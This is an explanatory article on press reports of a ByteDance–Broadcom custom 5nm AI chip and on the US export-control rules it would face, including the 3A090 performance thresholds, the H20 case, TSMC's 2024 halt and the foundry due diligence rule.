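# ByteDance's custom AI chip with Broadcom and the US export-control limits on it

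## What was reported about the Broadcom chip in 2024

In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, was developing an AI chip with the US chip designer Broadcom. Everything publicly known about the chip comes from press reports, nearly all of them based on anonymous sources. Neither company has announced the chip or published a specification for it, and ByteDance called the Reuters report false. The story drew attention because the US has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China since 2022, and an American company would be helping a Chinese one obtain an advanced chip of its own. The sources said the chip would comply with the restrictions.

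### Accelerators, ASICs and process nodes

Running an AI model is mostly multiplication and addition on very large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built to do that arithmetic, with many small calculating units working in parallel. Companies use accelerators for training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers using many examples, and for inference, in which the trained model answers requests. ByteDance has a use for both. It operates Doubao, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and its video apps TikTok and Douyin (the Chinese version) depend on models that choose what each user sees next.

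The usual accelerator is a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the US company Nvidia, which sells the same GPU to many customers for many kinds of program. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one customer or one kind of workload. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Denies Collaborating with Broadcom to Develop Dedicated Chips*, ASICs typically use little power and offer good performance for their cost, but they require a large upfront investment, take a long time to develop, and adapt poorly to other work. ASICs therefore suit a company that runs the same few programs on a very large scale.

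Like most chip designers, Broadcom owns no factory for making chips of this kind, so it relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation that packs transistors more densely, though the number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. Li (2024), in *Reducing reliance on NVIDIA, ByteDance reportedly partners with Taiwan Semiconductor*, pointed out that 5-nanometre (5nm) technology was one generation behind TSMC's best process in 2024 and was the same generation that Nvidia was using for Blackwell, its upcoming flagship.

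### How Broadcom turns a customer's plan into a chip

A chip design starts with requirements for which jobs the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers then settle the architecture, which divides the chip into calculating units, memory and the links between them. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the stages that follow. Designers write out the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, and other engineers test that code against huge numbers of simulated cases, which can take up to 70% of the effort in a project. Software then converts the code into logic gates, and physical designers place the gates on the die (the piece of silicon that becomes the chip) and wire them together. After final checks, the team sends the finished layout to the foundry, a handover known as the tapeout.

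The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils it uses to print circuits, and then spends three to four months processing the silicon wafers. The first chips often have faults. Correcting them can delay the chip by months and require a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process.

A company like ByteDance knows its own workloads well but may not have the engineers for all of this, so it can buy the rest from Broadcom. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* for the year to November 2025, its annual report to US regulators, describes a platform on which customers design ASICs for AI. The platform combines the customer's logic with processor cores, high-speed circuits for moving data on and off the chip, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Much of a chip's design is standard anyway.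 Wong and colleagues put the custom share of the design code at 20–30% in most modern systems-on-chip, and the rest is reused or licensed blocks.

Broadcom designs accelerators jointly with the customer and then coordinates their manufacture through TSMC, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Broadcom's $100B custom silicon bet*. Google has worked with Broadcom in this way since 2014, over seven generations of its own AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The same survey reports that every custom chip it covers also needs TSMC's advanced packaging to join the processor to its HBM, and that by 2026 packaging capacity was scarcer than capacity for making the chips themselves.

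Broadcom's speed was part of its appeal. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead attended the company's investor meeting in March 2024. He said in Futurum Group's *Broadcom “Enabling AI Infrastructure” Investor Meeting 2024* that Broadcom took one year to go from starting a design to volume production, compared with the three to four years typical for an ASIC.

### The Reuters report of 24 June 2024

The claims in Reuters' *China's ByteDance collaborates with Broadcom to develop advanced AI chip* (2024) differ considerably in strength because they rely on different numbers of sources.

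| Claim | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| ByteDance is working with Broadcom on an advanced AI processor | Two people familiar with the matter |
| The chip is a 5nm ASIC that would comply with US export restrictions, and TSMC would manufacture it | The same two people |
| The aims are lower procurement costs and a stable supply of higher-end chips | The same two people |
| TSMC will probably not start production in 2024 | The same two people |
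| Design work is well under way, but the tapeout has not started | One of the two |
| ByteDance has stockpiled Nvidia chips and allocated $2 billion to buying them in 2023 | One other person, briefed on the matter |
| ByteDance bought Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators in 2023 | Two further people |
| ByteDance has been hiring leading staff away from other Chinese AI chip firms | One person with direct knowledge |
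| ByteDance is advertising hundreds of semiconductor jobs, 15 of them for ASIC designers | Reuters' own check of the company's website |
| ByteDance has bought Broadcom's switches, the chips and devices that route data between servers | Broadcom's public statements |

A reader could have checked only the last two claims in this list. The job advertisements show that ByteDance was building a team of chip designers in 2024, but not that Broadcom was working with that team. ByteDance's purchases of Broadcom switches show a commercial relationship going back to at least 2022, and one of the switches, from the Tomahawk line, was a 5nm part. But Broadcom sells switches as finished products to many buyers, whereas, according to Reuters, no Chinese and American companies had publicly announced a joint project to develop a chip at 5nm or beyond since the 2022 controls.

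The timeline that sources gave Reuters is internally consistent. A chip that had not reached tapeout by late June would have come back from the foundry as test samples near the end of the year at the earliest, which ruled out volume production in 2024. The sources did not say when design began, and said only that production would not start that year. Some retellings were more definite. The Decoder's *ByteDance and Broadcom partner to develop AI chips* stated that production would begin the following year, which Reuters' sources had not said.

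ByteDance's past purchases explain why it might want such a chip. It had Nvidia's A100 and H100, bought before US restrictions took effect, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China and the US later restricted too. Chinese companies were competing hard for the weaker Nvidia chips still on sale and for Huawei's accelerators, the main domestic alternative. An ASIC designed to meet the export rules would have given ByteDance a supply it did not have to compete for with other Chinese buyers. ByteDance would still have depended on an American designer and on a foundry that US rules could reach.

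ByteDance and Broadcom did not answer Reuters' requests for comment, and TSMC declined to give one.

### Bloomberg's account and the 7nm processor

Bloomberg published a more cautious report on the same day. Huang (2024), in *TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom*, relied on one person familiar with the discussions, who confirmed that the two companies had talked about a purpose-built 5nm chip but said they had not reached a deal. Huang cited Reuters for the chip's compliance with US rules and for TSMC's role, so Bloomberg's story adds no independent support on either point.

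The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. A design that is well under way normally has paid engineers working on it, whereas talks without a deal suggest an earlier stage. Broadcom might have begun preliminary work before signing a contract for the whole project, or one of the sources might have been wrong or out of date. Neither agency published a document that would resolve the discrepancy.

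Bloomberg's source also said that Broadcom was already providing a 7nm AI processor for ByteDance's data centres, which the Reuters report did not mention. If this is right, the 5nm chip would have succeeded an existing product, and the companies would already have had some experience working together on accelerators. The claim comes from a single unnamed person, and Huang gives no name, quantity or performance figure for the older chip. Huang also describes the business between the two companies as mostly server and networking equipment.

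Huang also cited Broadcom's statement to investors in March 2024 that it had added a new customer for its AI accelerators and would begin shipping to that customer within a few months. Broadcom did not name the customer, and its press release for the investor meeting named no accelerator customers (Broadcom, 2024). Moorhead and his co-host Daniel Newman both attended the meeting. Moorhead said that Google and Meta were rumoured to be the first two customers and that nobody knew the third. Newman guessed that the third was a "fruit related" company, presumably Apple.

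It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that the new customer was ByteDance. Even if it is correct, the chips due to ship by the summer of 2024 cannot have been the 5nm design, which had not reached tapeout in June. They could have been the 7nm processor, in which case the March statement would support Bloomberg's source on the older chip but would not make the newer one any more certain.

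Later lists of Broadcom's customers do not resolve this. Jon Peddie Research includes ByteDance in its list. According to the 2026 survey by Tom's Hardware, Broadcom has confirmed six major customers for its custom accelerators, including ByteDance, but the survey does not cite Broadcom's statement. Neither list mentions a 5nm chip for ByteDance. TweakTown's *ByteDance's custom chip made by Broadcom has been canceled* repeated a social-media leaker's claim that the project had ended.

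### ByteDance's denial in June

On 25 June, ByteDance told the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai that the Reuters report was false (Lv, 2024, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Denies Reported Tie-Up With Broadcom on Advanced AI Chip*). Pandaily carried the same denial. In neither account does the company say which part of the report was wrong. Reuters had made at least five separate claims about the chip, and one serious error would be enough for a company to reject the whole report. Even a flat denial of a joint project is compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which the companies had talked but not agreed on anything.

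ByteDance also had reasons to keep any such project quiet. Reuters' sources had asked for anonymity because semiconductors are a sensitive subject in China, and the company was already under close political scrutiny in the United States over TikTok. These reasons do not show that the report was true, but they make a one-line denial weaker evidence against it. Lv also included older remarks by Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, who had said that different teams choose different chips because each type has its strengths. His remarks are consistent with ByteDance buying from several suppliers and designing some chips itself, but they do not mention Broadcom.

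### Two chips for 2026

In September 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance had designed two semiconductors and was aiming to have TSMC mass-produce them by 2026. It cited two people with direct knowledge, who said the chips could make ByteDance less dependent on Nvidia's costly products for developing and running AI models.

Other outlets relayed further details from the same story. Quartz reported that the chips were for training and inference and were still being designed, and that the plans were not final. Li wrote that the chips would use a 5nm process and that the planned volume was hundreds of thousands. Both said that ByteDance had ordered more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips for over $2 billion, and that Nvidia had not yet delivered all of them. Nvidia made the H20 to comply with the US rules for China.

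The summaries disagree on the expected savings. Quartz put them at billions of dollars, while Li put them at tens of billions. The order for H20s works out to about $10,000 a chip. At that price, even 900,000 would cost $9 billion, so replacing hundreds of thousands of H20s could not save tens of billions. Quartz's figure is therefore more believable, unless The Information was comparing ByteDance's chips with much more expensive Nvidia models.

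Li also reported that ByteDance hoped clusters of its own chips would deliver four times the computing performance of a single H100 at roughly the same cost. This was the only performance goal in any of the coverage. It doesn't establish how powerful each chip would be, because a cluster can contain any number of chips.

Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance taps TSMC to make its own AI GPUs* noted that ByteDance's programs ran on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs, so the company would also have to build and maintain its own software platform for a new chip. Other Chinese companies with their own accelerators had moved selected workloads to them and kept Nvidia's GPUs for the rest.

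ByteDance denied this report too, but at greater length than in June. Feng reports in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance denies reported plan to make self-designed chips* that the company rejected the account of a plan to have TSMC mass-produce its chips, but acknowledged having chip projects. In a Chinese-language statement that local media quoted, it said the projects were "in the early stage" and meant to reduce the cost of recommendations, advertising and other businesses. It added that all of them were "in compliance with relevant trade control regulations".

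ByteDance conceded more in this reply than in its June denial, now saying publicly that it was working on chips and had export controls in mind. The purpose it gave was also more modest than the one reported in the press. Choosing videos and advertisements is mostly inference on models that ByteDance already runs, while The Information's sources had spoken of developing AI models as well as running them. The description "early stage" is also hard to reconcile with what Reuters' source had said three months earlier, that a design was well under way, unless the two were talking about different chips.

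### Whether the June and September reports concern the same project

The projects reported by Reuters and The Information may well overlap. Both reports describe unfinished designs for 5nm AI chips, intended to reduce costs, that TSMC would manufacture after 2024. But Reuters described one chip and The Information two. Reuters' sources described Broadcom as central to the work, whereas The Information introduced the chips as ByteDance's own designs, made in collaboration with TSMC.

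Only Tom's Hardware explicitly linked Broadcom to the two chips. Its September article said that Broadcom was expected to design them, but not who expected this, and the writer may have combined the new story with the one from June. Quartz's summary does not mention Broadcom, and Li's mentions it only when recalling the Reuters report as separate, earlier news. Broadcom could have been doing the physical design for one or both of the chips, or ByteDance could have been running a second project without it. The published evidence does not show which, so details from one report may not apply to the chips described in the other.

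### The missing specifications

None of these reports gave the chip's operations per second, die size, memory capacity or type, power consumption or price. The first two matter most for the export rules, which set limits by calculated performance and, for some chips, by performance relative to die area. The 5nm process does not determine either figure, because a designer can use it to make a small, slow chip or a large, fast one. Memory and power figures would indicate whether the chip could handle large language models or only lighter work such as ranking videos. Nobody can check the promised savings without a price.

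Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim of compliance. The design was unfinished when Reuters' sources said the chip "would be" compliant, so they were describing an intention. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported that any US agency had reviewed the chip. In September, ByteDance gave an assurance that covered all its chip projects, but it didn't name any of them.

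## The performance limits the chip would have had to meet

A chip that TSMC made in Taiwan for ByteDance could comply with US export controls if its performance stayed below the level at which the controls begin, or if the US government gave permission to ship it. Permission was unlikely in June 2024, because official policy was to presume against licences for advanced AI chips going to China. Reuters' sources, who said the chip would comply, therefore probably meant that its designers intended to stay below the limits.

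### How US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods. Its control list places advanced AI chips under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090. BIS created this entry in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and rewrote it in a second rule of the same name (2023), which took effect that November. In the second rule, BIS argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems, and that China was seeking the chips to surpass the US and its allies militarily.

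Exporting a chip listed in 3A090 to China requires a licence. The 2023 rule also requires one for exports to other countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. BIS reviews both kinds of application under a presumption of denial. ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing, so it could not avoid the requirement by installing a listed chip in a data centre in Europe or Southeast Asia.

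In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved the headquarters requirement into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and some companies were then unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

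The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they have never been in the United States. TSMC's factories contain American machines, and designers of advanced chips generally use American software, so a 5nm chip from TSMC would almost certainly meet that part of the test. The advanced-computing version of the rule also requires that the item be one the control list specifies, such as a 3A090 chip, and that the seller know it is going to a covered destination. In 2024 the covered destinations included China and companies with a Chinese parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* widened them to any location in the world.

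According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the restrictions on 3A090 chips also cover the associated software and technology. A chip's technology includes its design data, so Broadcom would have needed a licence to send the technology for a listed chip to ByteDance's engineers in Beijing, even before TSMC had made one.

All these requirements apply only if the chip meets the definition in 3A090. If its performance is too low to qualify, the advanced-computing rule gives the US no authority over a shipment from Taiwan to China.

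### Total processing performance and performance density

The first measure in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Many chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length puts the different speeds on one scale. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

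Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that TSMC has used since its 16nm generation. All of a 5nm processor die would count, but a designer could not lower the density by adding a large, cheap die made with older planar transistors to the package.

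The original 2022 entry covered chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. In 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with a density test. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, the density test was meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power.

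The 2023 rule divided the chips into two paragraphs, with two ways to fall into each.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Below a TPP of 4,800, both paragraphs apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, which would include an accelerator for ByteDance's servers. The 2023 rule treated paragraph b less strictly by creating a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Under this exception, a seller could notify BIS 25 days before shipping a paragraph b chip to China and wait to hear whether it needed a licence. A ByteDance chip in paragraph b might therefore have complied this way. Reuters' sources did not say whether the companies planned to keep the chip outside both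 paragraphs or to notify BIS.

These thresholds appear to be unchanged as of December 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gave the same figures for paragraph a in April 2025. The latest major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, and its summary lists no change to them. The entry now also has a paragraph c, which covers HBM.

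### A hypothetical chip at four sizes

Suppose a data-centre chip performs 250 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and no other bit length gives it a higher TPP. Its TPP is 250 × 8 = 2,000. This is below 2,400, so the first line of paragraph b does not apply, but it is above 1,600, so the classification depends on performance density.

| Applicable die area | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
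| 300 mm² | 6.67 | 3A090.a |
| 400 mm² | 5.00 | 3A090.b |
| 625 mm² | 3.20 | 3A090.b |
| 700 mm² | 2.86 | Outside both paragraphs |

The chip falls outside the controls only if its die is larger than 625 mm², since 2,000 ÷ 625 is exactly 3.2. If the designer instead reduced the speed to 199 trillion operations per second, the TPP would be 1,592 and the die could be any size.

By the same arithmetic, a chip with a single processor die has to stay below a TPP of 2,400 to avoid both paragraphs. At 2,400 or more, its density would have to be below 1.6, which requires an area greater than 1,500 mm², and standard lithography machines cannot print a die larger than about 858 mm². Just below 2,400, the die has to be larger than about 750 mm². A designer could exceed 2,400 by joining several large dies in one package, but would pay for a lot of silicon to get a modest gain in permitted speed.

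### What the limits leave of the advantage of 5nm

3A090 does not mention 5nm or any other process node, but its density test removes part of the benefit of a newer node. Smaller transistors let a designer fit the same computing power into a smaller die, so each wafer yields more chips. But a chip with a TPP of 2,000 must have a die larger than 625 mm² whether TSMC makes it at 7nm or 5nm. The 5nm version would probably cost more, because wafers for newer processes are more expensive.

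Nvidia's chips show how far the limits are below what the technology can do. The A100, a 7nm chip from 2020, has an 826 mm² die and a performance density of about 6.0. The H100, which TSMC makes on a 5nm-family process, has a TPP of about 15,800 on an 814 mm² die, giving it a density of about 19. A ByteDance chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 would have to keep its performance density below 3.2, about half the A100's and a sixth of the H100's.

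A 5nm process would still use less power per operation, which matters to a company running thousands of chips all day. The designer could also use the extra area for on-chip memory, so the processor waits for data less often. Both improvements help with inference without raising TPP. A 5nm ASIC within the limits could therefore have been worth making, even though it would have been far slower than an H100 at peak.

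The goal Li reported, of clusters with four times the performance of one H100, was compatible with the export rules. Measured by TPP, such a cluster would need at least 27 chips just under the 2,400 maximum, or 40 just under 1,600. Both are ordinary cluster sizes.

### Nvidia's H20 and the controls outside the list

Nvidia had already built a chip to these limits. It lists the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. The H20 uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100 with much of its computing capacity disabled, so its density is about 2.9. It therefore fell outside both paragraphs of 3A090.

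Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed much more than the rest of its performance. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM and can transfer 4 terabytes a second to and from it, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the standard H100. Its connections to other chips are as fast as the H100's. When a language model generates an answer, the processor must repeatedly fetch the model's stored numbers from memory, and the speed of that transfer often matters more than arithmetic speed. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2023 that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at this kind of inference.

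At a defence forum in California in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off in a way that let China do AI, she would control the new chip the very next day. But the H20 stayed on sale without a licence for more than a year.

Nvidia told investors that in April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of them. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It imposed the requirement by writing to Nvidia directly and did not change the thresholds in 3A090. Three months later, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences.

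Meeting the 3A090 limits would not have guaranteed ByteDance permanent access to a chip. If Broadcom had paired a slow processor with very fast memory, as Nvidia did, BIS could have sent Broadcom or TSMC a letter like the one it sent Nvidia. A less powerful chip for ranking videos would have been less likely to be restricted, but ByteDance would still have had to pay for years of design work without knowing whether the limits would change.

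### The argument over chips that fit under the threshold

Critics of the threshold approach point out that AI companies rarely use one chip at a time. By TPP, about seven H20s equal one H100, and their fast connections make them practical to combine. BIS acknowledged that chips can be combined when it introduced the density test in 2023, and again in 2025 when it cited the danger of a Chinese supercomputer. After the government changed its position on H20 sales that July, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and 19 other security specialists and former officials wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose them. They argued that the H20's strength in inference would speed up China's most advanced AI work.

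The case for allowing such chips is that controls on a capability need a boundary, and goods on the permitted side are meant to be available. A few days after her warning, Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China because most of them would have commercial uses. But she said the US could not allow the sale of the most powerful chips for training China's leading models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also written in 2023 that it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade. One member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods if the controls were too broad.

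The two sides disagree mainly about how much protection the inefficiency of pooling slower chips provides. A buyer who replaces one H100 with seven slower chips needs more electricity, packaging, memory and networking. During training, the chips also have to exchange results constantly, so dividing the work among more of them causes delays. These inefficiencies slow down a company with a limited budget or supply, but they do not set a fixed limit on the total computing power it can assemble.

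The limits in 3A090 would have hindered ByteDance less in choosing videos and advertisements, the work it said its chips were for, than in training a large language model. A recommendation system answers millions of separate requests, and an operator can send each one to a different chip with little communication between the chips. Raimondo drew a similar distinction between commercial chips and those for training leading models, although the thresholds depend on a chip's performance and not on what its buyer does with it.

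### The rules since January 2026

The US has since eased its policy on some much faster chips. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100.

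The thresholds in 3A090 still apply, and the 21,000 figure affects only how officials judge licence applications. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 still needs a licence for China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem". The conditions include independent testing in the United States before export and compliance procedures at the Chinese buyer.

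A custom ByteDance chip would be unlikely to benefit from the easier policy, which covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. This one was for a single Chinese customer. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), the policy also covers only exports from the United States, and shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. If the custom chip fell under 3A090 and shipped to ByteDance from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it would meet neither condition. ByteDance could therefore find it easier to obtain an H200 than a custom chip with a third of the H200's TPP.

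The November 2026 rule addresses pooling differently, by counting the computing power of whole data centres. It requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will give companies with a Chinese parent more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. But this control covers only chips that are already controlled, along with related items, so a data centre could still combine any number of chips that fall below the 3A090 thresholds.

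The rule's new data-centre licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, including those of social media companies, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption seems to fit ByteDance's business closely, but it covers only computing power that a company uses remotely. The older licence requirement still applies to any controlled chip shipped to ByteDance itself, even one used only to recommend videos.

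## Who may have an advanced chip made: the TSMC cut-off and the foundry rule

When Reuters reported on the Broadcom chip in June 2024, a Chinese company could have TSMC make an AI chip without a US licence if the chip stayed below the performance limits. By the end of January 2025, staying below those limits was no longer enough. The US government had made TSMC stop producing advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and had then told all foundries to treat advanced chips as controlled unless an approved company vouched for them. Both steps came before the ByteDance chip is likely to have reached volume production.

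### The TSMC chip in a Huawei product

The US put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2019 and cut it off from chips made with American technology in 2020. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei. In October 2024 The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked TSMC whether it was making smartphone or AI chips for Huawei. *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’* (Lim, 2024) reports that officials may also have been looking into whether TSMC checked its orders well enough to stop Huawei from getting chips through intermediaries. TSMC replied that it would investigate and contact customers and regulators if it had reason to suspect a problem.

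A chip made by TSMC turned up in an AI system that Huawei was selling. The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to China, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced designs from 13 November 2024. The halt covered designs at 7nm and below, and TSMC needed explicit US government permission to resume work for a given customer.

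The same summary mentions ByteDance only as a TSMC partner on chips meant to rival Nvidia's, not as one of the customers that TSMC notified. But the halt would have covered the 5nm design, as well as the 7nm processor that Bloomberg's source said Broadcom was already supplying. Because the halt depended on the process node, even a slow 5nm AI chip outside 3A090 needed permission.

ByteDance could not easily have used a foundry other than TSMC. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips, but US restrictions on sales to China apply to them too. US officials doubted that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, a Chinese foundry, could produce 7nm chips in large volumes.

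### The presumption in the foundry rule

BIS published the foundry due diligence rule on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the earlier safeguards had failed. Since 2023, foundries had been expected to investigate any order for a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to combine them into a more powerful package. Some contracts prevented foundries from examining the design file, and a chip's performance can be hard to work out even with the file.

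The new rule is based on the process node, which the foundry can check for itself. When a foundry or a packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at the 16/14nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. Because of the presumption about data centres, the company cannot use the exemption for less powerful chips that are not for data centres. If it cannot overcome the presumption, it must meet all the licence requirements for a 3A090.a chip. For a shipment from Taiwan to ByteDance, that would probably mean a refusal.

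One way to overcome the presumption is for the chip's designer to give the foundry a datasheet or other attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that the chip is outside 3A090.a. BIS must have approved the designer, or the designer must meet the conditions for a temporary status called "authorized".

Alternatively, a foundry that packages the chip itself can attest that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit, as long as it does the packaging outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. If another company does the packaging, that company must be on BIS's list of approved packagers and make the attestation itself. The original list had 24 companies, including TSMC and Samsung.

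The buyer's own word is never enough to overcome the presumption. A chip that exceeds the limits still needs a licence even if the presumption is overcome.

### Transistor limits and large dies

The limit is 30 billion transistors, rising in later years for packages without HBM.

| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
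| 2028 | 30 billion | Higher limit not stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap for 2028 is in the published text, which contains another slip. Under the last paragraph of the same note, as BIS printed it in January 2025, foundries are to presume that chips below these limits are controlled. This is almost certainly a drafting error, because it contradicts the rest of the note and BIS's own explanation.

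The transistor count includes every advanced logic die in the package. A foundry can multiply the area of each die by the highest transistor density the process allows, which usually overestimates the count. If the result is near or above the limit, the foundry can use design software to estimate the actual number from the layout file.

A smaller die makes this test easier to pass but the performance-density test in 3A090 harder. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on its 814 mm² die, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at about 305 mm². But a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a die larger than 625 mm² to avoid 3A090, and at the same density it would have over 61 billion transistors. To stay under 30 billion, its designer would have to pack the transistors less than half as densely as Nvidia did, which would waste much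 of the benefit of a 5nm process.

A ByteDance chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 would therefore have depended on a designer's attestation. A chip below 1,600 can have a die of any size, so it could have qualified by transistor count. The January 2025 text allowed this regardless of who had designed the chip, so TSMC could have packaged a small chip designed entirely by ByteDance, counted its transistors and shipped it to China without a licence, provided the chip really was outside 3A090 and no other restriction applied.

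### Approved and authorized designers

BIS approved 33 designers when it issued the rule. Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek are on the list, along with Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The officials who chose them considered each company's export-control record, its ownership, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion.

ByteDance cannot join the list because the rule excludes any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. BIS reasoned that such companies might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information to get restricted chips made.

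Authorized status was for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. It was open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in a country from one of two US-designated groups of partners, if they were not located in China and had no Chinese parent. These designers had to agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. Each report includes the designer's contact details, the product names and the quantity sold.

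The report also includes a form with 21 questions about the customer. Some concern signs of a shell company, such as a missing website, an invalid address or an offer to pay more than the market price. Others concern whether any company in the designer's corporate hierarchy, or any other party to the transaction, has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country. A "yes" doesn't stop the sale, but the foundry must resolve it before going ahead. Every order from an authorized designer working for ByteDance would have led to a "yes". This quarterly reporting doesn't cover approved designers such as Broadcom, although BIS still expects foundries to check them.

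Authorized status was due to become much narrower on 13 April 2026. Less than a week earlier, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December. After that, only designers that have applied for approval can be authorized, and only for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers. The change has no direct effect on Broadcom, Qualcomm or MediaTek, whose approval has no expiry date, though BIS can suspend or revoke it.

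### Whether the rule is still in force

The foundry rule is still in force, although its status was in doubt for a time. BIS issued it a day after the AI Diffusion Rule, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* described the two as working together. In February 2025, BIS (2025) confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement also applied to chips caught by the foundry presumption. So when the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it became unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied outside China.

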